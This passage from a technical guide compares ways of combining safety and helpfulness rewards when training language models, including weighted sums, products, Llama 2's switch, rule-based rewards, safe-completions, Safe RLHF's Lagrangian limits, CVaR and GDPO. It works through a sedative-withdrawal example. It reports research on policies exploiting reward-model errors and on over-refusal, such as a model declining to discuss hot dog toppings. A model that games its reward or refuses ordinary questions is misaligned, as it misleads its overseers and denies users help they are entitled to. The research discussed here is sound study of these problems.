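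Even when the policy can mix answers, it is hard to control the mix by choosing weights. Without a drift penalty, the best policy for a × safety + helpfulness always gives answer A when a is below 0.29, B when a is between 0.29 and 6, and the curt refusal (answer C) when a is above 6. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that there are often infinitely many best trade-offs when policies can be random. But almost every choice of weights here leads to a policy that gives only one answer, and at exactly a = 6 every mixture of B and C ties.

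Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a term that rewards randomness, which rounds off the corners. In four simulated robot tasks, their algorithm did better than earlier weighted-sum methods without this term. The drift penalty in language-model training has the same effect. If the four original answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the policy gives the curt refusal 27% of the time when a is 5, 50% when a is 6 and 73% when a is 7. The claim that sums miss trade-offs is therefore a weak objection to how most developers train language models.

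A better objection is that the average may be the wrong goal. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall between any average and its best achievable value. With equal weights on the sedative question, the best policy under this rule gives the full instructions in one reply out of nine and answer B in the rest. This balances the averages well but doesn't help a person who receives the full instructions.

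In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) distinguish two goals that are equivalent under a weighted sum. One applies the formula to the average scores, which suits a company that processes thousands of similar jobs. The other applies it to each outcome and then averages the results, which suits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. Suppose half of a policy's answers score 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and the other half score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness. If the formula takes the minimum of the two scores, the first method gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. A medical team should therefore apply its formula to each answer before averaging.

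Mertens and colleagues add that one problem can involve several timescales, such as when a toxin is harmful both in one large dose and in small doses over years. Similarly, a medical chatbot could give several replies that are each acceptable alone but add up to a dangerous plan. A formula applied to each reply separately would not detect the danger.

### Four answers under three simple formulas

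The sedative answers show how much the formula matters:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| B: risks explained, with a useful next step | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| C: curt refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| D: vague reply | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.3 |

All three formulas rank B first. But the equally weighted sum gives dangerous instructions the same score as a curt refusal, and the product and the minimum score the dangerous instructions higher. Those two formulas treat the qualities alike, so they penalise a very unhelpful answer as much as a very unsafe one. People often suggest them as safer than a sum because one bad score keeps the result low.

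The ranking of the worse answers matters when the policy fails to produce a good one. Suppose a GRPO group contains only A, C and D. Under the sum, A and C both get an advantage of 0.71 and D gets −1.41, so training reinforces the dangerous instructions as strongly as the refusal. Under the product, A gets 0.36 and C gets −1.36. Under the minimum, A gets 0 and C gets −1.22.

A sum with unequal weights works better here. With twice as much weight on safety, the totals are 2.5 for B, 2.1 for C, 1.7 for D and 1.3 for A, which is probably the order a doctor would choose. But the same weight has to serve every prompt, unless training adjusts it along the way. Suppose a full answer about vitamins scores 0.9 on both qualities, and a hedged one scores 1.0 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness. Any safety weight above 3 gives the hedged answer the higher total. A team that needed a weight of 4 to deter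 some rare and very dangerous answer would also get over-refusal on vitamins. Nonlinear formulas are useful because they can penalize a very unsafe answer heavily while treating scores of 0.9 and 1.0 almost the same.

Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. An answer that scores −2 and −3 has a product of 6, so it would beat an answer that scores 2 on both, which has a product of 4.

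### Llama 2's switch

Meta avoided adding the scores when it trained Llama 2. It used a rule that picks one of them:

R = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
R = helpfulness score, otherwise

Both scores lie between 0 and 1 at this point. Meta then converted the chosen score back to an unbounded scale and standardised it, which made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the drift penalty.

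On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The tags on prompts were supposed to cover much of the rest. If a dangerous prompt had no tag, an unsafe answer that scored above the threshold would receive its full helpfulness score.

For the sedative question, the winning answer depends on whether the prompt is tagged. If it is, only the safety score counts, and the curt refusal wins with 1.0 against 0.9 for answer B. If it isn't, only helpfulness counts, because all four safety scores are above 0.15, and the full instructions win with 0.9, so B loses in both cases. A small error near the threshold can also change the reward a great deal. If the safety model had given the full instructions 0.1 instead of 0.2, their reward for the untagged prompt would have dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, tying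 with the refusal.

The switch does prevent high helpfulness from making up for a very low safety score, which a sum allows. It would suit the medical team better if it still gave some credit for helpfulness on tagged prompts when the answer was clearly safe.

### Rewarding answers that are good on every count

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, begin with a goal instead of a formula. They call an answer good on some quality if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer, and they want the policy to give answers that are good on every quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of beating the reference on quality i is σ(r_i − r_i^ref). If the judgements on different qualities are independent for a given answer, the probability of beating it on all of them is the product of these probabilities. Taking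 logarithms turns the product into a sum:

R = Σ_i log σ(r_i − r_i^ref)

For example, one answer might have a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, about 4.4, because the second answer's high harmlessness score offsets its low helpfulness score. The chance of being good on both counts is 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, training on the new formula makes the first answer 1.8 times as likely as the second.

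The formula also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. When an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, training on the raw score makes it 10 times as likely under the trained policy, while training on the transformed score makes it only 1.01 times as likely. The reward model probably can't tell such answers apart reliably, so optimizing for the difference mostly exploits the model's errors.

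Wang and colleagues tested the formula by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on HH-RLHF. They compared it with the best of nine weightings of a plain sum. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. The formula produced more wins than the plain sum, both in reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of many sampled answers. Its lead was largest among policies that had moved far from the starting model under a weak drift penalty, because those trained on the plain sum had begun to exploit the reward models. In a separate test on harmlessness alone, policies trained on the raw score often just told users to see a therapist or a lawyer, and the formula made this less common.

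This is good evidence against a plain sum, though the test measured exactly what the formula is designed to achieve. A team that cared more about safety than balance might count wins differently. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data, so it could share some of the smaller models' mistakes.

If the scores in the table are read as probabilities of beating a reference, the log-sigmoid sum is the logarithm of their product, so the formula alone still ranks sedative answer A above C. The team can change this by choosing a stricter reference for safety, much as it would adjust the weights in a sum. Raising that reference by 1 point lowers A's chance of beating it from 20% to 8%, and A's product falls from 0.18 to 0.08, below C's 0.10.

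The reference values also have to vary by prompt. In a test on helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues found that a constant reference of zero gave worse results than leaving the scores untransformed. When they trained for both qualities, they set the helpfulness reference at about the 75th percentile of the starting model's answers to each prompt. The assumption of independence can also fail. If a halo effect makes the same judges like an answer on both qualities, an answer with a 90% chance of being good on each could have a 90% chance of being good on both, instead of 81%.

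### Penalising scores below a threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from economics. The Inada conditions describe someone for whom the first piece of bread is worth a great deal and each further piece is worth less. Applied to a score r with an acceptable level τ, the version they found best is

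I(r) = log(r − τ + 1), if r is above τ
I(r) = b · (r − τ), if r is τ or below

Above the threshold, further gains add less and less to the reward. Below it, b sets how steeply the reward falls. Another parameter controls how quickly the reward flattens above the threshold, and setting it to 1 gives the logarithm.

The team could transform only the safety score, with τ at 0.5 and b at 2, and add the helpfulness score unchanged. The totals would be 1.04 for B, 0.51 for C, 0.48 for D and 0.30 for A, which puts A, the dangerous instructions, last. With b at 1, A would score 0.60, higher than the refusal. Ranking A last also depends on treating safety differently from helpfulness, which the plain product and minimum do not do.

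Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with τ at 0 and b at 2, transforming only the harmlessness score. A larger language model compared its answers with those of a model trained on an equally weighted sum. Excluding ties, it rated the first model's answers better 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. But the sum was a weak baseline. The researchers tuned the settings of their own formula but not the weights of the sum, and the model trained on the sum answered a question about hot dog toppings by saying that it was not a doctor.

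They also tried removing each part of the formula:

| Version | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 75% | 52% |
| No flattening above the threshold | 65% | 60% |
| No extra penalty below it (b = 1) | 88% | 7% |

Without the flattening, the formula only doubles the slope below zero, and it does about as well overall. In the last row, b is 1, so a change in harmlessness never counts for more than it does in the plain sum, and above the threshold it counts for less. One would expect a more helpful model, but this one mostly avoided answering. The formula doesn't explain that. Variation between training runs may have played a part, so the other differences in the table also deserve some caution. The threshold of zero is also arbitrary for Bradley–Terry scores, as Wang and colleagues' result with a constant reference suggests. A team using this method should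 set τ using answers that people have labelled as just acceptable.

### Fitting the safety term to the helpfulness model

OpenAI has used another approach since it launched GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The details are in Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. The developers break a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" or "complies with the request". A language model estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true. The total reward adds these to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

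R = r_helpful + Σ_i w_i φ_i

This is still a weighted sum, but the developers don't choose the weights by hand. They generate several answers to each prompt, including an ideal one, some flawed ones and an unacceptable one, and fit the weights so that the total ranks them correctly. For each pair, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 to dangerous instructions and 0 to a polite refusal, and the only statement that differs is "complies with the request". With a weight of −2, the instructions total 1 and the refusal 0, so the loss is 2. With a weight of −4, the instructions total −1 and the loss is 0. The fit stops pushing there, which keeps the safety term from swamping the helpfulness score. If the team replaced the helpfulness model, it would have to fit the weights again, but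 this takes only minutes on a laptop.

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. One had learned only from helpfulness data. Another also had safety data from human raters, and the third used the rule-based rewards instead:

| Training | Safe answers, human evaluation | Safe requests answered, human evaluation | Safe answers to unsafe WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
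| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" summarises its human evaluation with an F1 score, which combines the percentage of answers that were safe with the percentage of harmless requests that were not refused. The rule-based model scored 97.1, the model trained on human labels 91.7, and the model trained only for helpfulness 95.8. However, the F1 score gives refusals of harmless requests the same weight as unsafe answers. On prompts from real conversations in WildChat, the rule-based model gave unsafe answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. For questions about overdoses, a team might reasonably accept some over-refusal to get the lower rate of unsafe answers.

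The experiment nearly tests separation, because the human labels went into the same reward model as the helpfulness data while the rules stayed outside it. But it also replaced human judgement with a language model's and changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning, so any of these three changes could have produced the gain. In a further test on medium-sized models, adding the rules to the overcautious reward model cut over-refusals by 16%, so a separate term can at least correct a fault in a joint model without new human labels for it.

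The method depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%. OpenAI says the method is harder to apply to subjective judgments, such as what makes a good essay. Warmth might also be hard to reduce to such statements.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI adopted a product for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that trains a model to be as helpful as the safety policy allows, instead of training it to decide whether to refuse. One reward model scores safety s and another scores helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1:

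R = h × s

Two definitions keep this product from favouring dangerous answers. An answer with a severe violation gets s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. Only minor or borderline violations get intermediate scores. The helpfulness model also gives credit for indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting a safe alternative.

If the full sedative instructions count as a severe violation, their reward falls from 0.18 to 0, below the curt refusal's 0.10. A refusal that explained why stopping suddenly is dangerous and told the user how to arrange a gradual reduction with a doctor might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. Its reward would be 0.6, close to answer B's 0.63. The policy can then earn a high reward even when it can't safely answer the question, and a curt refusal is no longer an easy way to score well.

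Before this stage, the model learns from three kinds of example answer: direct answers, high-level answers that leave out dangerous detail, and refusals that redirect the user. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, changing the test from whether the user seemed to be asking for forbidden advice to whether an answer would make harm materially easier.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models trained in much the same way as o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One model learned to refuse or comply, and the other had safe-completion training. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data were the same. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, collected four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade them.

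The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could be innocent or harmful. It was about as safe on harmless and malicious prompts overall, but slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. When it gave an unsafe answer, the potential harm was usually less severe. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts, and by more than 1 point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

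Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal gets 1 point, a refusal with safety information gets 2, and one with useful alternatives can get 3, so a model trained to redirect users will score higher almost by definition. The averages also leave out unsafe answers. If one model answers a difficult prompt unsafely and the other answers it safely but vaguely, only the vague answer counts, so the two averages cover different prompts.

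The human evaluation is more convincing because it avoids both problems. Reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe. Reviewers found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with ties in the rest.

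The same pattern appeared when OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model trained to refuse. GPT-5 scored 9 points higher on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

Even that experiment doesn't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because it compares refusal training with safe-completion training, which differ in their example answers, in what the reward measures and in the credit for indirect help. The credit for indirect help may well have mattered more than the multiplication, since a weighted sum could also include it. The experiment also doesn't compare separate reward models with a joint one, and a joint model that accurately predicted h × s would have the same best policy as separate models whose scores are multiplied. MORLAIF's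 experiments found no detectable difference between formulas for merging the scores.

The medical team can compare formulas before it trains anything. Mu and colleagues measured how often their total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one on prompts they had not used to fit the weights. The team could ask doctors to rank several sampled answers to each of a few hundred questions, then count how often each formula ranks a worse answer first. It should repeat the count after removing the best answer to each question, because the sum, the product and the minimum all rank B first for the sedative question, and their faults appear only when B is missing.

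## Setting a safety limit instead of a weight

A weighted sum makes the medical team say how much helpfulness one point of safety is worth, and few people could answer that. A limit asks an easier question: how unsafe may the answers be on average? Constrained training then makes the answers as helpful as possible within the limit:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ limit

Cost is a score that rises as answers become more harmful. The team chooses the limit, and the algorithm finds the weight.

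### How Safe RLHF works

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues train two independent reward models. One is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of helpfulness. The other, the cost model, learns which of two answers is more harmful. A limit needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack, so the cost model's loss also uses the raters' safe/unsafe labels:

loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s_worse · C(worse)) − log σ(s_better · C(better))

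Here C is the cost, "worse" means more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. If the model gives an answer a cost of 2, the label term adds 0.13 to the loss when the answer is unsafe and 2.13 when it is safe. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

In the first round of training, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test answers as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked 74.47% of pairs. A plain Bradley–Terry model trained on the same round's labels correctly classified only 55.4% of answers and ranked 69.5% of pairs, so its scores gave no usable threshold between safe and unsafe answers.

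Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead. They use the Lagrangian method, which turns a limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

average helpfulness − λ · (average cost − limit)

The policy tries to raise this quantity, and λ moves to lower it, so λ grows whenever the average cost is above the limit. The algorithm alternates between two updates. First, the policy generates answers, both models score them, and PPO updates the policy on (helpfulness − λ · cost) / (1 + λ). The division stops the scores from swamping the drift penalty as λ grows. Then the algorithm adjusts the multiplier, using a moving average of recent costs:

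ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

The learning rate α sets how fast λ changes. With α at 0.01, λ at 1 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, λ rises by 2%. Once the average cost is below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more again.

### The multiplier in the sedative example

Suppose the medical team requires an average safety score of at least 0.8 on the sedative question. The starting policy averages 0.7, and λ, the weight on safety, starts at 0.5. The covariances showed that safety initially rises only if λ is above about 0.74, and that helpfulness falls if λ is above about 1.43.

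To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the drift penalty, use the exponential update with η = 0.5, and let λ change by a fixed multiple of the shortfall in safety. The slow run adds the shortfall itself to λ after each update, and the fast run adds ten times the shortfall:

| Update | Slow run: λ | Safety | Helpfulness | Fast run: λ | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.690 | 0.532 | 0.50 | 0.690 | 0.532 |
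| 2 | 0.61 | 0.687 | 0.560 | 1.60 | 0.733 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.692 | 0.582 | 2.27 | 0.796 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.704 | 0.600 | 2.32 | 0.842 | 0.524 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 0.813 | 0.656 | – | – | – |

In the slow run, safety falls at first because λ is too small. It starts to rise at the third update, slightly before λ reaches 0.74. This happens because the policy already gives answer B (the risks explained, with a useful next step) more often, which lowers the threshold to about 0.65. The run takes nine updates to meet the limit, but helpfulness rises throughout.

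The fast run meets the limit after four updates, but its multiplier overshoots 1.43 at the second update and helpfulness drops. When it reaches the limit, 23% of its answers are curt refusals, compared with 7% in the slow run. With further training, the multiplier would fall and helpfulness would recover, but a team that stopped at the limit would ship a model that still gives those refusals.

A multiplier can also keep rising and falling. Agnihotri (2025) warns in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their limits only weakly. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the alternating updates so that the final policy, which is the one a team deploys, provably converges.

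### Results over three rounds

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and trained it for three rounds. In each round they collected answers from the latest model, paid for new labels, retrained both scoring models and ran constrained training again. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that worked.

Human raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the third-round model's. In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, the third-round model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means it would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The labels cost about $70,000 and the training equipment about $120,000.

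This improvement can't all be attributed to the limit, because three rounds of fresh labels and targeted attack prompts would probably have made a model trained with fixed weights much safer too.

Two ablations come closer to isolating what helped. In the first, the researchers ran ordinary PPO with a reward model trained on a single overall preference per pair, a kind of label raters had agreed on less. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. That run lacked both the separate labels and the limit, so it doesn't show which mattered. In the second, they replaced the cost model with the output of a safe/unsafe classifier, and harmlessness again improved much less. It therefore seems to help to learn how harmful an answer is, not only whether it is unsafe.

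One table in the paper lists a "unified" reward model with 73.95% ranking accuracy, below the 75.73% to 78.13% of the models from individual rounds. "Unified" here means trained on labels pooled from all three rounds. Helpfulness and harmlessness still had separate models, so the lower figure does not measure the effect of combining the two qualities in one model.

### How much comes from finding a good weight

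Dai and colleagues also compared Safe RLHF with training on helpfulness − ν · cost, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

In theory, the right fixed weight should work just as well. For any given λ, the policy trains on the single reward r − λc, where r is the helpfulness score and c is the cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, then for some λ, the best policy for this reward with a drift penalty also solves the constrained problem. Once the multiplier settles, it is therefore an ordinary weight. Economists would call it a shadow price, the amount of helpfulness gained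 by relaxing the limit by one point.

In the sedative example with β at 0.1, the policy that just meets the 0.8 limit has a multiplier of about 0.54. That is below the 0.74 needed to raise safety at the start, because the covariances change during training. A team that fixed the weight at 0.54 would see safety dip before it rose, but with enough training it would reach the same policy.

Safe RLHF's advantage over the seven fixed weights could have several causes. The grid was coarse, with nothing between 0.5 and 1 or between 2 and 5. In practice, training stops before it converges, so a weight that adapts during training may reach a better policy in the same number of steps. The formula for the fixed-weight runs also doesn't divide by 1 + ν, so large weights may have outweighed the drift penalty. A direct test would repeat the training with λ frozen at the value where it had settled, keeping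 Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ and using several random seeds.

Even if such a test showed no difference, the method would save the team from training one policy per weight. It still needs some tuning, though. Between the first and second rounds, Dai and colleagues changed the limit from 0 to −3, the multiplier's starting value from 1 to 0.5, and its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.04.

### Floors under the other qualities

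The medical team can reverse the roles, maximising safety while keeping average helpfulness and warmth above a floor:

maximise average safety, subject to average helpfulness ≥ 0.5 and average warmth ≥ 0.5

These floors are the starting averages in the sedative example, so the starting model already meets them. Each floor gets its own multiplier. Training on safety alone lowers helpfulness at a rate of 0.07 and warmth at 0.02. As helpfulness drops below its floor, its multiplier grows. At 0.7, the rates become:

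| Quality | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Safety | 0.095 − 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.046 |
| Helpfulness | −0.07 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0 |
| Warmth | −0.02 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.022 |

Helpfulness holds steady, and safety still rises at about half its original rate. Warmth rises along with helpfulness, so its multiplier shrinks towards zero and its floor doesn't slow the rise in safety. The team doesn't need to predict this. If warmth later began to fall, its multiplier would grow again, while a fixed weight would stay the same.

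Agnihotri's MOPO algorithm has the same structure, maximising one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. A threshold protects only what its reward model measures, and only on average. Helpfulness could fall on questions about medicines and rise on questions about diet without the average dropping below the threshold.

### Ceilings against over-optimisation

Beyond some point, further training raises a reward model's score while people rate the answers lower. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* for rewards that combine several reward models. They found that the correlation between the models affects the points at which over-optimisation begins.

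Suppose the helpfulness and warmth models each score true quality plus a shared error, such as a liking for long answers. The two true qualities are independent with a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 0.5, and people start to dislike the answers once the average error has risen by 2. By the covariance law, training on the helpfulness score alone raises that score by 1.5 per unit of training, of which 0.5 is error, so people start to dislike the answers when the score has risen by 6. Training on the sum of both scores raises the helpfulness score by 2 per unit, of which 1 is error, so the dislike starts at a rise of 4. A ceiling found by training on one score at a time would therefore be too high for training on both.

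Moskovitz and colleagues treat these points as targets and use Lagrange multipliers to keep each score near its target. To find the targets, a team can train policies on the reward without a drift penalty and plot the results against a trusted evaluation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which adapted the method to a single reward model, did this several times and kept the most conservative point. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a version that searches for the targets during a single training run. Either way, the team needs an evaluation it trusts more than its reward models, which for medical advice probably means evaluation by doctors.

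### What an average limit allows

An average safety of 0.8 on the sedative question sounds cautious. But without a drift penalty, the most helpful policy that meets this limit gives the full, dangerous instructions (answer A) one time in seven and answer B otherwise:

(1/7) × 0.2 + (6/7) × 0.9 = 0.8

This policy averages 0.73 for helpfulness, compared with 0.70 for always giving B. Training therefore leads to as many dangerous answers as the limit allows, for a gain of 0.03. The team could tighten the limit to 0.9, but a policy could then offset some dangerous answers with extra refusals, which score 1.0. Methods published in 2025 and 2026 address this weakness in different ways, and some also address the related problem that the measured average may differ from the true one.

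*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) focuses on measurement error. Its method, HC-RLHF, makes the limit stricter during training by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. It then tests the policy on prompts kept out of training and approves it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". With 4,000 test answers, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the measured average would have to be at least about 0.10 below the limit for the policy to pass.

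In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject one that broke the limit. In single runs with a larger model and limits from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, as scored by the cost model, on prompts like those in the test. HC-RLHF trains that model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. In Dai and colleagues' ablation, a cost model trained with this loss barely separated safe answers from unsafe ones, so a high-confidence bound at zero may not correspond to what a doctor would consider safe.

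### Limits on the worst answers

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare whole distributions of cost. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the policy's answers and of the starting model's answers, compares them rank by rank, and requires the improvements to add up to a set amount. A team can give more weight to the worst ranks. For example, conditional value at risk (CVaR) counts only the worst share of answers, such as the worst tenth. If the medical team required the worst tenth of its sedative answers to average at least 0.6 for safety, a policy that mixes A and B could give A only about 4% of the time, instead of 14%.

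RAD's requirement adds up improvements and ignores ranks that got worse. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if no rank gets worse, a condition they say is typically met near the end of training. With equal weights, a policy could satisfy the requirement by greatly improving its ordinary answers while its worst ones deteriorated.

The results are mixed. According to the cost model, 97% of the CVaR version's answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for the equally weighted version and 88% for another version. But the CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, a language model judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A version whose weights rise exponentially towards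 the worst answers did better, and was judged less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.0% of comparisons and more harmful in 19.9%.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original aim of allowing no unsafe answers. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. SafeDPO takes pairs labelled for helpfulness and edits them using safe/unsafe labels. If raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it swaps them. If both answers are unsafe, it drops the pair. An optional margin pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. *BSO* (2026) calls this margin a heuristic, though Kim and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best policy.

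If raters marked only answer A as unsafe, SafeDPO would rank the other sedative answers by helpfulness, with B first and the curt refusal last. In theory A's probability goes to zero, but a network trained on about 27,000 pairs can still give unsafe answers to new questions. In tests, safety came close to 100%, but the model also showed what Kim and colleagues call conservativeness. SafeDPO also loses most of the control that separate scores offer, because helpfulness and safety are separate only in the labels, and the team has no safety score to monitor or limit to adjust.

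### Applying the limit when the model answers

A team can also leave the policy unchanged and apply the limit when the model generates answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does this with a method called LARA. It samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts, scores them for reward and cost, and calculates the multiplier λ that would just meet the limit. Because average cost never rises as λ increases, a binary search can find λ. For each user's question, the model then generates several answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc. If the limit changes, the team recalculates λ instead of retraining the model.

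On 1,024 test prompts, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a multiplier λ of 0.6, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF had the best balance of the two. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, a pattern that resembles a halo effect. But the reward and cost models come from the Safe RLHF project and use data closely related to LARA's, so they may also be detecting differences that matter little to other evaluators.

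Before training, the medical team could run the same calculation on the answers it has already sampled and scored. This would give a starting value for λ and show whether those answers could meet the limit at all.

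## Keeping the rewards apart in the policy update

A weighted sum, a product and a multiplier all reduce the scores to one number before the algorithm calculates an advantage. The medical team could instead calculate an advantage or a gradient for each reward and then combine them. In GRPO, adding the advantages gives a different result from adding the rewards because dividing by the group's standard deviation is nonlinear.

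### What GRPO loses by normalising a sum

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, show the loss in a case with two answers. Each answer earns 0 or 1 on each of two rewards, so its total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, both the gap and the standard deviation double, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. An answer that meets both goals gets no more reinforcement than an answer that meets one. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of answers. The sedative figures below divide by the number of answers.)

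Conflict between the rewards also amplifies noise because, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out, negative covariance shrinks the shared divisor. In the sedative example, the variance of safety plus helpfulness is 0.095 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.055. Without the conflict it would be 0.195, so the conflict makes GRPO's advantages almost twice as large for the same gap in totals.

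In an extreme case, a group might contain only two responses. One is a refusal that scores 1.00 for safety and 0.10 for helpfulness, for a total of 1.10. The other gives dangerous instructions and scores 0.20 and 0.91, for a total of 1.11. GRPO turns that 0.01 difference, which is surely noise, into a full-sized advantage for the dangerous instructions.

Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2, so the two cases get different advantages. But when Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools this way, it never learned the required output format.

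### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises once more across the batch, which contains the answers to every prompt in that update:

A_k(j) = (r_k(j) − group mean of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k)

A(j) = w₁A₁(j) + … + w_nA_n(j)

final advantage(j) = (A(j) − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + ε)

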